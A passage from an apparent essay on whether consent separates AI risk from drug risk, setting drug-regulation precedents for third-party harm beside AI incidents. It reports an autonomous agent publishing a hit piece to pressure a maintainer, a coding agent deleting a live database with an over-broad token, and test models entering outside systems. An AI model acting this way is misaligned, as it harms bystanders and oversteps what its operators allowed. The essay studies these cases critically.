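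The FDA had already acted on one such harm by the time the committee reported. In 2012, Endo Pharmaceuticals had reformulated its painkiller Opana ER to discourage people from snorting it, but some began injecting it instead. In Scott County, Indiana, 181 people had been diagnosed with HIV by late 2015, most of whom had injected the drug. An FDA advisory committee voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks, and in June 2017 the agency asked Endo to withdraw it (FDA, 2017). This was the first time the FDA had sought to remove an opioid from the market because of the public health consequences of abuse.

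Endo complied. Patients who had swallowed their tablets as directed then lost a drug that might have been working well for them, because other people had misused it. The patients' consent did not cover the risk to people in Scott County.

Congress confirmed in 2018 that the FDA may include misuse in its assessments of controlled drugs. The FDA's draft guidance, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), said the agency would consider risks to "both patients and nonpatients", including children, teenagers and visitors in the patient's home. It said companies should supply evidence from sources such as poison centres, police data and internet forums, but would not have to show that a new opioid was better than existing treatments. *Comments on the FDA’s Draft Guidance for Industry*, from the campaign group Public Citizen, called the draft "woefully inadequate" because it described what officials would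 consider but gave companies little instruction on what evidence to collect.

That criticism still applies, because the draft lacks the common measure the National Academies committee wanted for comparing different outcomes. Readers cannot tell how many poisoned children would outweigh a given amount of pain relief, or whether the FDA has a view on it. The agency held a public hearing in September 2019, but the FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026) page still listed the guidance in May 2026 as a draft and "not for implementation". Even without the guidance, officials can consider harm to people who never took a drug, as they did with Opana ER.

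A smaller share of prescription opioids now seems to be diverted to illicit use. Pain News Network's *Illicit Use of Rx Opioids Down Significantly* quotes US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimates that 0.53% of hydrocodone and 0.69% of oxycodone will be diverted in 2026. Those figures probably leave out many of the tablets that teenagers take from a bathroom cabinet. In 2025, 2.0 million Americans still misused prescription painkillers in a given month, according to SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*, though some of them were patients misusing their own. Doctors have also prescribed far fewer opioids over the past decade, for many reasons, so the FDA's broader assessment can't explain much of the drop in diversion.

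### Thalidomide and isotretinoin: restricting access

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 babies were born with missing or shortened limbs and other damage. The United States had few cases because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for better safety evidence. In 1998, the FDA approved the drug for a painful complication of leprosy, and it later became an important treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Isotretinoin, which treats severe acne, damages the brain, heart or face of roughly a fifth to a third of the babies exposed to it in the womb.

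A child born with a malformed heart bears the harm and never agreed to the drug, whatever one believes about the moral status of a fetus. This case differs from harm to a stranger because the mother usually has strong reasons of her own to prevent the injury.

The FDA takes fetal harm into account and has approved both drugs on condition that companies restrict them. As with natalizumab, prescribers, pharmacies and patients must enrol in a programme. A woman who could become pregnant must use contraception and have a negative pregnancy test before receiving each month's supply. This lets the pharmacist withhold the drug instead of relying on the patient to remember a warning.

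The thalidomide programme has worked well. About 124,000 patients had enrolled by the end of 2004, with only a handful of confirmed pregnancies. But preventing pregnancies was relatively easy, because only about 5% of the patients were women who could become pregnant. In Brazil, where thalidomide was also used to treat leprosy under weaker controls, doctors reported new cases of affected babies in 2007.

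Isotretinoin is harder to control because many of the patients are young women. In 2006 the FDA tightened the rules with iPLEDGE, a compulsory national registry. Shin and colleagues (2011) studied patients of one large Californian health system and found 2.7 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment under iPLEDGE, against 3.1 under the previous programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tkachenko and colleagues (2019) found a larger fall in national reports, from 768 pregnancies in 2006 to no more than 310 in any year from 2011 to 2017, although some pregnancies go unreported and better contraception may explain part of the fall.

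Restriction also burdens patients who pose no such risk. Men must enrol in iPLEDGE too, and when its administrators moved it to a new website in December 2021, many patients of both sexes could not get their medicine for days or weeks. A programme like this protects outsiders by making the drug less convenient for every patient, which is easier to defend when the harm is as severe as it was with thalidomide.

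### Lozenges and sleeping pills: relying on the patient

A man who uses testosterone gel can protect his children by washing his hands and covering the treated skin. Fentanyl lozenges and tablets for severe cancer pain call for more care, since a single dose can kill a child. Under the REMS for those products, the prescriber must explain the danger and how to store the drug safely. The patient signs a form to confirm that they understand, as they would with a consent form, but here they are promising to protect somebody else.

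Such promises are easy to obtain but hard to enforce. Hendricks and colleagues note that patients leave about half of the opioids prescribed after surgery unused, and often keep the leftovers in an unlocked medicine cabinet. Changing the container has worked better than asking people to be careful. US law has required child-resistant packaging for most oral prescription drugs since 1974, under rules from a separate agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The economist Gregory Rodgers estimated in 1996 that this packaging had prevented about 460 deaths of young children by 1992, a reduction of up to 45% in the expected death rate.

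Sleeping pills endanger people other than the patient. Someone who takes zolpidem (Ambien) may still be impaired when they drive to work the next morning, and may hit a cyclist. Hansen and colleagues (2015) followed more than 400,000 drivers in Washington State and found that people who started taking zolpidem had about twice the crash rate of non-users. Poor sleepers may crash more often anyway, so the drug may not account for the whole difference. The study did not separate injuries to patients from injuries to others.

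In 2013, the FDA halved the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, who clear the drug more slowly. Eight hours after the old standard dose, about 15% of women had enough left in their blood to impair driving, compared with 3% of men. A year later, the agency approved a newer sleeping pill, suvorexant, only at lower doses than the manufacturer had wanted, partly because of driving tests. In both cases, officials took the danger of impaired driving into account and lowered the dose to reduce it. They relied on label warnings, patients' judgement about whether to drive, and the traffic police to limit the remaining risk.

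### Polio vaccine and antibiotics: leaving it to another body

The FDA shares responsibility for opioids with the DEA, which enforces drug law. In 1999, a doctor who treated addiction petitioned the DEA to put tighter controls on combination painkillers containing hydrocodone. The DEA took five years to send the FDA its data. In 2008, the FDA advised against a change, partly because it feared patients would get too little pain relief. It reversed its position in 2013, and the DEA tightened the controls the following year, 15 years after the petition. The National Academies committee attributed the delay to the agencies' different perspectives. After the change, prescribing fell substantially, but when the committee reported, nobody had yet shown that people's health had improved.

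Dividing the work went better with the polio vaccine in the United States. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which a vaccinated child sheds for several weeks. Other people can catch it, and usually benefit, because it immunises them too. Very rarely, it paralyses the child or somebody close to them. US health officials recorded 125 cases of this paralysis from 1980 to 1994, roughly one for every 2.4 million doses. Forty of the cases were in healthy contacts of vaccinated people, such as a parent who changed a baby's nappies.

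The FDA took over the licensing of vaccines in 1972, about a decade after the oral polio vaccine came into use, but an advisory committee to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended which vaccine children should get. While wild polio was a serious threat, the committee accepted the rare cases of paralysis that the oral vaccine caused. By the 1990s, the vaccine caused almost all the paralytic polio in the country, so the United States switched to an injected vaccine of killed virus. The switch was complete from 2000 and ended the domestic harm. Congress had also let injured contacts of vaccinated people claim from its vaccine compensation scheme, so the government did not simply accept their injuries.

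The harm worldwide has been much greater. Where many people are unvaccinated, the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can spread from person to person for months and mutate until it can paralyse again. In 2016, the countries still using the oral vaccine removed from it the type of virus responsible for most of these outbreaks. But that type was still circulating in some places, and children born after the switch had no gut immunity to it. Evaluators commissioned by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative concluded in 2024 that the switch had failed, with more than 3,300 children paralysed. One outbreak reached New York State in 2022, where the virus paralysed an unvaccinated man, although the United States had not used the oral vaccine for 22 years.

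Even so, the oral vaccine has done far more good than harm. Polio paralysed about 350,000 people in 1988 and now paralyses hundreds in most years. The vaccine also protects many people who never took a dose. Health officials have since used more than a billion doses of a more stable oral vaccine, which seems to revert much less often, though it has caused some outbreaks too.

Antibiotic resistance spreads the harm much more widely. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria in a patient and leaves resistant ones more room to multiply. The resistant bacteria can then spread to relatives, hospital patients or people in another country. The Global Burden of Disease study estimated that resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Doctors can rarely link a particular death to a particular prescription, because many courses of treatment contributed to the resistance and the bacteria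 may have passed through many people.

The FDA ordinarily approves a useful human antibiotic even though other patients will one day suffer from resistance to it. Refusal would make little sense, because those patients will need new antibiotics. Since 2003, the agency has required each label to remind doctors, in at least four places, to prescribe the drug only when they have good reason to suspect a bacterial infection. Even so, Fleming-Dutra and colleagues (2016) estimated that about 30% of American outpatient antibiotic prescriptions in 2010 and 2011 were unnecessary. Hospitals, insurers and the CDC bear much of the responsibility for reducing them.

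The agency set a stricter test for animal antibiotics. Farmers fed antibiotics to healthy livestock to make them grow faster, and in 1977 the FDA announced that it intended to end this use of penicillin and tetracycline. For decades, it struggled to prove that the practice harmed people. In 2003, it instead asked companies applying to sell new antibiotics for animals to show "reasonable certainty of no harm to human health". Under that test, faster growth could not justify a risk to people outside the farm. But the older products stayed on sale for growth promotion until 2017, when companies gave up that use at the FDA's request. That year, sales of medically important antibiotics for livestock fell by a third. The delay suggests that who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal when harm is hard to trace.

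### Bystanders to medical research

A clinical trial can harm people who never enrolled in it. In some HIV vaccine studies, participants agree to stop their usual medicines so that researchers can see whether the vaccine controls the virus. Lelièvre and Hocqueloux reported in 2019 that one such participant had infected a sexual partner, who had given no consent, while off treatment.

US research rules contain little about people who never took the drug. Under the Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research, an ethics board must find that the risks "to subjects" are reasonable in relation to the benefits and to the knowledge the study should produce. The board has no explicit duty to weigh risks to bystanders, though some boards raise them. The rule also directs boards to disregard the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. Boards must consult the community before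 approving certain emergency trials without individual consent, but the main purpose of this requirement is to protect the patients who will enter the trial.

Some kinds of research get additional review. At institutions that take US government money for gene research, a biosafety committee reviews work with engineered genes, and at least two of its members must come from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Funders can also seek advice on ethics. In 2017, an ethics panel convened for the US National Institutes of Health advised against deliberately infecting volunteers with Zika virus, partly because the volunteers might infect sexual partners and, through them, a fetus. The panel thought such a trial could become acceptable later, and researchers at Johns Hopkins University have since run one with safeguards that included an inpatient stay and contraception.

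Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people, has the most elaborate protections for bystanders. Pigs carry some viruses in their DNA, so breeders cannot remove them by keeping the herd clean. If one of these viruses adapted to a patient on immunosuppressive drugs, it could spread to the patient's family and perhaps much further.

Under federal guidelines, breeders keep source animals in closed, screened herds. Researchers store samples from the animal and the patient for 50 years so they can trace an infection that appears late. Recipients should accept monitoring for life, never donate blood, and tell their close contacts about the risk and how to reduce it, but they do not need those contacts' permission. The guidelines are hard to reconcile with research participants' usual right to leave a trial at any time. A recipient who stops attending check-ups exposes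 other people to risk, but there is no comfortable way to make them return.

The evidence so far is reassuring but limited. Paradis and colleagues (1999) tested 160 people who had received living pig tissue and found no infection with the inherited pig viruses. But in 2022, David Bennett became the first person to receive a gene-edited pig heart, and it carried a different pig virus that screening had missed. The virus may have contributed to his death two months later, but there was no sign that it had spread to anyone else. The FDA allowed the first formal trials of gene-edited pig kidneys to begin in 2025. One of the companies involved, eGenesis, also disables the inherited viruses in its pigs, which protects the patient's contacts without requiring them to do anything.

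### How far the contrast with AI survives

These cases show that drugs, like AI, can harm people who never agreed to use them, so consent does not cleanly separate the two. Drug regulators have dealt with such harm for decades, and they have sometimes restricted or removed a drug that willing patients wanted. An AI regulator that restricted or removed a system to protect people who never used it would have precedents.

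Most drugs do not seriously endanger anyone except the patient. When one does, officials can usually identify the product and how it harms other people, whether through skin contact, exposure during pregnancy, pills taken from a medicine cabinet or impaired driving. Protection has worked best where someone could intervene before the harm occurred, as a pharmacist does by asking for a pregnancy test, or where a safer product could replace the dangerous one. It has worked worst against antibiotic resistance, which kills far more people than the other harms described here. The mechanism of resistance is known, but resistance spreads by many routes and can seldom be traced to a source.

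AI systems fall at different points along this range. With tenant screening, a regulator could examine the errors and require a way to correct them. It is much harder to predict how an agent might damage a distant hospital's network, even if investigators can trace the damage afterwards. A general-purpose model can cause both kinds of harm, and others that its developer has not thought of. A regulator approving such a model would routinely have to consider harm to outsiders, which the FDA has been able to treat as an exception.

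## Who bears the harm when AI systems go wrong

An AI system can harm four groups: its users, people on whom someone else uses it, bystanders to an agent's actions, and society at large, when the harm has no single victim. The argument from consent applies best to users, because they usually chose the product, and much less to the other groups. The same failure can harm more than one group.

### Users and the people a system is used on

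A 60-year-old man who wanted less chloride in his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide he bought online. Three months later he went to hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning and stayed for three weeks. His doctors published the case in 2025 as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They never saw his conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

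This man resembles a patient in most respects. He chose the product, hoped it would make him healthier and suffered the harm himself. But unlike a patient, he had no label to read or pharmacist to ask, so his choice was poorly informed.

Mary Louis had no such choice. In 2021 she applied to rent a flat in Massachusetts from a management company that used SafeRent, an automated service that scores prospective tenants. Her score was too low, although she could show 16 years of punctual rent payments and had a housing voucher to cover part of the rent. When she asked the management company to reconsider, it replied that it did not accept appeals. Louis became a lead plaintiff in a class action alleging that the scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for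 five years unless an independent body validated its method.

SafeRent's software is far simpler than a general-purpose model, but anyone a landlord assesses with AI is in the same position as Louis. Applicants can refuse the assessment only by looking for another flat, and many never learn that software scored them. Louis's case reached court because she knew what had happened.

### Bystanders to an agent's actions

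Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free code library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. In February 2026, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small change to make the library run faster. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, a program for operating autonomous agents. Shambaugh rejected the change. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

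The agent searched Shambaugh's earlier contributions for material and used it in a post portraying him as a hypocrite, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

For days nobody knew who was running the agent. Its operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account in a later post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator described the agent as an experiment in contributing to scientific software. It ran on a schedule with very little supervision and used models from several companies. The operator denied telling it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the agent's post before it appeared. But its standing instructions encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not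 to back down.

Outsiders can't fully check this account, and people do sometimes pose as AI agents. 404 Media called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and pointed to Moltbook, a social network for agents where humans were clearly behind much of the most striking activity. If the operator told the truth, though, no person decided to attack Shambaugh. He had never used the agent. His only dealing with it was to reject its work, and that rejection set off the harm, whereas a patient who refuses a drug avoids its side effects.

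The damage in the PocketOS case was commercial. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to handle bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment. The agent sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the agent had used an access token, a kind of digital key, with much broader powers than the task needed.

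PocketOS chose to run the agent, so it was the user. The rental companies had chosen PocketOS but had no say in how it wrote its software. They lost access to their bookings, and TechRound reported that when customers came to collect cars, staff could not find their reservations. Most of those customers had probably never heard of PocketOS, Cursor or Railway. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, PocketOS and Railway have since said that the data is restored. The incident was therefore modest, but a similar deletion at a hospital could have injured people before anybody recovered the records.

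According to disclosures in July 2026, AI models still being tested had entered the computer systems of outside organisations. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, those organisations had not agreed to take part.

### Harm with no single victim

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who arranged the calls, said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

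Biden still won the primary, and nobody has shown that the call changed the result. Some people may have stayed home because of it, but they would be hard to identify. The more lasting damage may be that voters, including those who never received the call, have less reason to trust a familiar voice on the telephone. The loss to each voter is small, and no voter could have prevented it by declining to use the software.

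Like antibiotic resistance, harm of this kind seldom has one traceable source. It is also the easiest kind to exaggerate, because someone can claim that AI is eroding trust in elections without identifying an injured person, and a sceptic can't easily disprove it. A regulator would need population-wide measurements, such as surveys of trust or turnout, and even then other causes could explain a change.

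### Victims of a chatbot's user

Suzanne Adams, 83, does not fit neatly into any of the four groups. In August 2025, her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her at the home they shared in Connecticut and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and Sam Altman that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped to direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). He had also discussed delivery drivers and shop workers with ChatGPT, which allegedly portrayed them as enemies too. According to the complaint, this was the first case against an AI company over harm to a third party (Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*, 2025). OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was still training ChatGPT to recognise mental distress.

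Soelberg's own estate has also sued OpenAI, over his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused OpenAI's request to halt that case while the state court dealt with the killing. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged him to harm somebody else. For the same reason, a developer could test how its chatbot affects distressed users and learn little about the danger to the people they live with.

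A San Francisco court is now handling the Adams case together with other ChatGPT lawsuits. In August 2026, the judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Most of the other cases concern harm to users.

A larger set of claims followed the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children. OpenAI had removed the shooter's account in June 2025 for breaking its rules, but a second account remained active. Seven lawsuits filed in April accused the company of negligence for failing to alert the police after it had flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning" (OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). Thirty more people who were present,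 including students and teachers, sued in September (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The government of British Columbia has also sued.

OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also tried to keep the shooter's conversations secret, but in December a federal judge ordered their release with most of the redactions removed (The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). Those records should give outsiders a better idea of what the chatbot contributed.

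In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing about the plan and was not obliged to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Nobody disputes that the people killed in these cases took no part in the conversations, but the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations. It will be difficult to show what a chatbot contributed, because a person with violent delusions might have acted on them without it. A drug trial would use a comparison group to estimate the drug's effect, but nobody has similar evidence about chatbots and killings.

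### Why it matters that an agent acts

In each of these killings, a user read what the chatbot wrote and then decided to act. The need for a human decision gives other people some protection, because most users would ignore an appalling suggestion, and a relative or the police may notice the danger in time. It also means a court can hold the user responsible, whatever it decides about the company.

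An agent can act without a person first reviewing its output. When Cursor's agent sent its command to Railway, nobody at PocketOS read the command and decided whether to carry it out, so the model's output directly affected the rental companies. Nine seconds was also too short for anyone to notice the mistake and stop it.

People had still made choices earlier on. Someone had created a digital key that could delete live data, and MJ Rathbun's operator had given the agent a combative personality and let it publish without review. But they were deciding what an agent could do in general, with no particular victim in mind, so they had no particular person to warn or ask. A manager about to delete a client's records can call the client first, but someone who leaves an agent running overnight doesn't yet know what it will do or whom to call.

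Shambaugh worried about the lack of consequences. A human contributor who publishes a spiteful attack risks their own reputation, but MJ Rathbun had little to lose, and nobody had yet claimed responsibility when The Decoder covered Shambaugh's argument. The operator later gave him an explanation but remained anonymous, which only partly addressed his concern.

Drugs can also reach outsiders by accident. Testosterone gel, for example, can transfer to another person, but only through skin contact, which the label can warn about and clothing can block. An AI agent with access to email, code and a bank account can affect outsiders in many ways, and may do so in one its user did not expect. This is the main reason agents make the consent problem worse than chatbots do, even when both run on the same model.

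Users can restore human review by requiring the agent to ask before it deletes, publishes or pays for anything. This should prevent some accidents, but the user loses some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and a person who has approved 50 harmless requests may not read the next one. Human review also does not always help outsiders. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew an article about the Shambaugh affair because it contained quotations that an AI tool had invented. A journalist could have checked them before publication. Employees could also have overridden Mary Louis's score, but their company told her that it did not do so.

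### What incident databases can and cannot show

A few cases can show that AI systems harm non-users, but not how often. Public databases of AI incidents seem the obvious place to look for that information. The AI Incident Database groups press reports by event and lists the organisations involved. Its record of the PocketOS case lists the company as the deployer and includes the disruption to its rental customers. A regulator could use many such records to find recurring problems, such as agents with more powerful access than they need, and to see which kinds of outsiders they affect.

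Neither this database nor the one run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) seems to have a published figure for the share of harm that falls on non-users. Someone could sort the entries by hand, but some would be hard to classify. PocketOS, for example, was both the user and a victim, and its customers were victims too. The result would also depend on whether the analyst counted incidents, businesses or stranded drivers.

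A more serious problem is how events get into the databases. The PocketOS founder's post about the deletion drew more than 6.8 million views, which helps explain why so many journalists wrote about it. A tenant who never learns that software rejected her will not appear in any record, and neither will most people who follow a chatbot's bad advice and recover at home. These gaps affect both users and non-users, so it is unclear which way they would bias a count. The databases' descriptions of events can also be unreliable. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated and a notice that the information does not represent the organisation's official views.

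Even a complete list of AI incidents would not be enough to calculate a rate of harm. Researchers could calculate the risk of the brain infection PML on natalizumab because they knew how many patients had taken the drug and how many of them had developed the infection. For AI agents, they would need to know how many tasks agents had carried out and how many outsiders each task could have affected. Developers may have figures for the tasks, but the number of people exposed to an agent is hard even to define.

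### What 272 experts expected

Without good counts, researchers have asked experts for their judgement. The largest such study on this question is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

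The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to a risk and how responsible each was for dealing with it. The seven were developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialised systems, companies that deploy AI, infrastructure providers such as cloud companies, governance bodies such as regulators, users, and "affected stakeholders". The last category included members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, even if they didn't use the systems themselves.

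Users and affected stakeholders received the highest vulnerability ratings, with medians of 4 to 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. Developers mostly received 3 to 4, because they face lawsuits and reputational damage more than direct injury. Infrastructure providers typically received 2. The responsibility ratings were nearly the reverse, with general-purpose developers and governance bodies scoring 4 to 5 on most risks and affected stakeholders only 2 to 3. One expert wrote that affected stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

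Saeri and colleagues point out that the same gap between vulnerability and responsibility exists in other industries. The public is most vulnerable to aviation accidents and the side effects of drugs, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main responsibility for preventing them. Mandatory standards and liability in those industries help to protect people who cannot protect themselves, but the researchers consider such arrangements for AI to be new or missing. Drugs and AI are comparable in who is responsible for preventing harm, but a patient can refuse a drug, while the study's affected stakeholders often cannot refuse exposure to AI.

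The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one if companies and governments took no further precautions. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to about 12%. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

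These figures are startling, but they are estimates rather than measured frequencies. The experts specialise in AI risk, not forecasting, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, and for some risks as few as 34 people had the relevant expertise. The precautions were also described vaguely, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

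The definition of catastrophe makes the numbers harder to interpret. A $100 billion loss counts the same as a million deaths, although most people would consider the deaths far worse. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030, but these are not directly comparable because the tournaments used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. The 24 probabilities also can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

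The vulnerability ratings are more useful than the probabilities for the question of consent, but a rating of 5 measures how exposed and sensitive a group is, not its share of the total harm. The study also groups rejected tenants, bystanders to AI agents and the general public together as affected stakeholders. It gives good reason to think that experts see both users and non-users as highly exposed, so it does not support the idea that AI harm falls mainly on outsiders.

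### The harm to users and their thin consent

The lawsuits suggest that harm to users is also common. By July 2026, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits in the San Francisco proceedings alleging that ChatGPT had led people to kill or otherwise harm themselves, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In a separate case, a Florida pastor says he put off medical care because of ChatGPT's advice until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Lawsuits are no better than incident databases for estimating what share of harm falls on users, since a family can sue more easily when it can find the conversation on a relative's phone. But an account of AI risk that covers only the harm users impose on others leaves out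 many of the people who say AI has hurt them.

Non-users can also benefit from AI. If MJ Rathbun's code had been good and Shambaugh had accepted it, Matplotlib would have run slightly faster for everyone who draws charts with it, including people who avoid AI. PocketOS's customers may have had cheaper or better booking tools when its coding agent worked properly. Driverless cars could make the roads safer for people who never ride in one. The oral polio vaccine likewise helped many outsiders and harmed a few. But the outsiders who benefit are often not the ones who are harmed, and none of them chose to take the risk.

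Users did choose, but their consent often amounts to clicking a button. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened the terms of service spent less than a minute on them on average, and nearly all agreed to a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

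Reading the terms carefully would not help users much with most risks. OpenAI's terms sensibly warn users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice, but this is closer to a "swim at your own risk" sign than to a drug label. A patient considering natalizumab can learn the chance of PML and refine that estimate with a blood test. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night has no comparable figure for the chance that it will reinforce a delusion. There is also no prescriber who knows the user's history and might advise against using it. The company can change the model after the user has agreed to the terms, and an employee whose firm requires an AI tool may not be able to refuse it without serious consequences.

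Users may not even know what happens to what they type. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI lets outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A court has not yet decided whether they are right. If they are, users have failed to understand who can read their conversations, which is much simpler to understand than a chatbot's psychological effects.

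Users' thin consent weakens the contrast between them and non-users but does not remove it. The man who ate bromide could have checked the advice with a doctor, and most chatbot users can stop whenever they like, whereas Adams could not end her son's conversation and Shambaugh could not switch off the agent. Better warnings and clearer terms might make users more like well-informed patients, but they would not do the same for non-users, because no agreement between Soelberg and OpenAI could have included his mother's consent.

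## Whether the public can consent to AI risk

One way to make up for the missing consent of non-users such as Suzanne Adams would be to ask the whole public to accept the risks of AI. People who never used it would then at least have a say before anyone got hurt. Philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether a population can consent to a risk, mostly in relation to chemical plants, power stations and phone masts.

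### Engineering as an experiment on the public

The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experiment in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. Engineers test a chemical plant before it opens, but they discover some of its effects only once people live beside it. The neighbours are in much the same position as participants in a clinical trial, so Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers should obtain their informed consent.

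The comparison fits some technologies better than others. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks from its record. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because reactors have run for more than 50 years but there is hardly any experience of storing waste for 10,000 years. AI agents are clearly experimental. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun called it an experiment, and Scott Shambaugh became part of that experiment without knowing.

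An engineer can't collect signatures from everyone downwind of a factory, so Martin and Schinzinger proposed consent by proxy for such cases. Under their proposal, somebody must first circulate the "information that a rational person would need" widely and in plain language. A group representing many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk must then agree on their behalf.

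### Hansson's dilemma

In 2006, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent does not survive the move from the clinic to the public. A patient who refuses warfarin leaves everyone else free to take it. A resident who refuses the risk from a chemical plant can avoid it only by moving away or by stopping the plant, which also decides the matter for the neighbours. The argument runs as follows:

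1. Informed consent includes each person's right to refuse the risk.
2. When a risk falls on a whole population, nobody can spare one person without sparing the rest.
3. So either each affected person can veto the project, or some people must bear a risk they have refused.
4. If each person has a veto, almost no large project can proceed.
5. If they do not, the public has not given informed consent.

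The veto would apply to much more than factories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that any resident could forbid everyone else to drive in the town, and that people with such powers would soon create "a society of stalemates".

Hansson had two other objections. Nobody can say precisely who the affected people are, so nobody knows whose consent to seek. Consent is also an answer to a finished proposal, whereas people may want to help shape it. The car rental companies that lost their bookings might have been happy for PocketOS to use a coding agent as long as it could not delete live data, but a yes-or-no question about AI coding agents would not have let them set that condition.

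The proxy scheme faces the same dilemma. Martin and Schinzinger did not make clear whether the representative group had to be unanimous. Van de Poel observes that requiring unanimity would give each member a veto, while a majority decision would hardly be informed consent. He adds that the information a rational person would need may not exist yet for an experimental technology.

Hansson thought companies could seek informed consent from individual customers and employees. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, considered this for nanomaterials, whose health effects are poorly known. They thought this uncertainty need not rule out consent, since approved drugs also turn out to have unexpected side effects. They were more concerned about dependence. A worker may think hard about a hazard at work and still have no real choice, because "reflection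 cannot compensate for an absence of alternatives". Hansson's dilemma therefore leaves room for AI users to consent, provided they can refuse, and is most serious for everyone else.

### Replies to the dilemma

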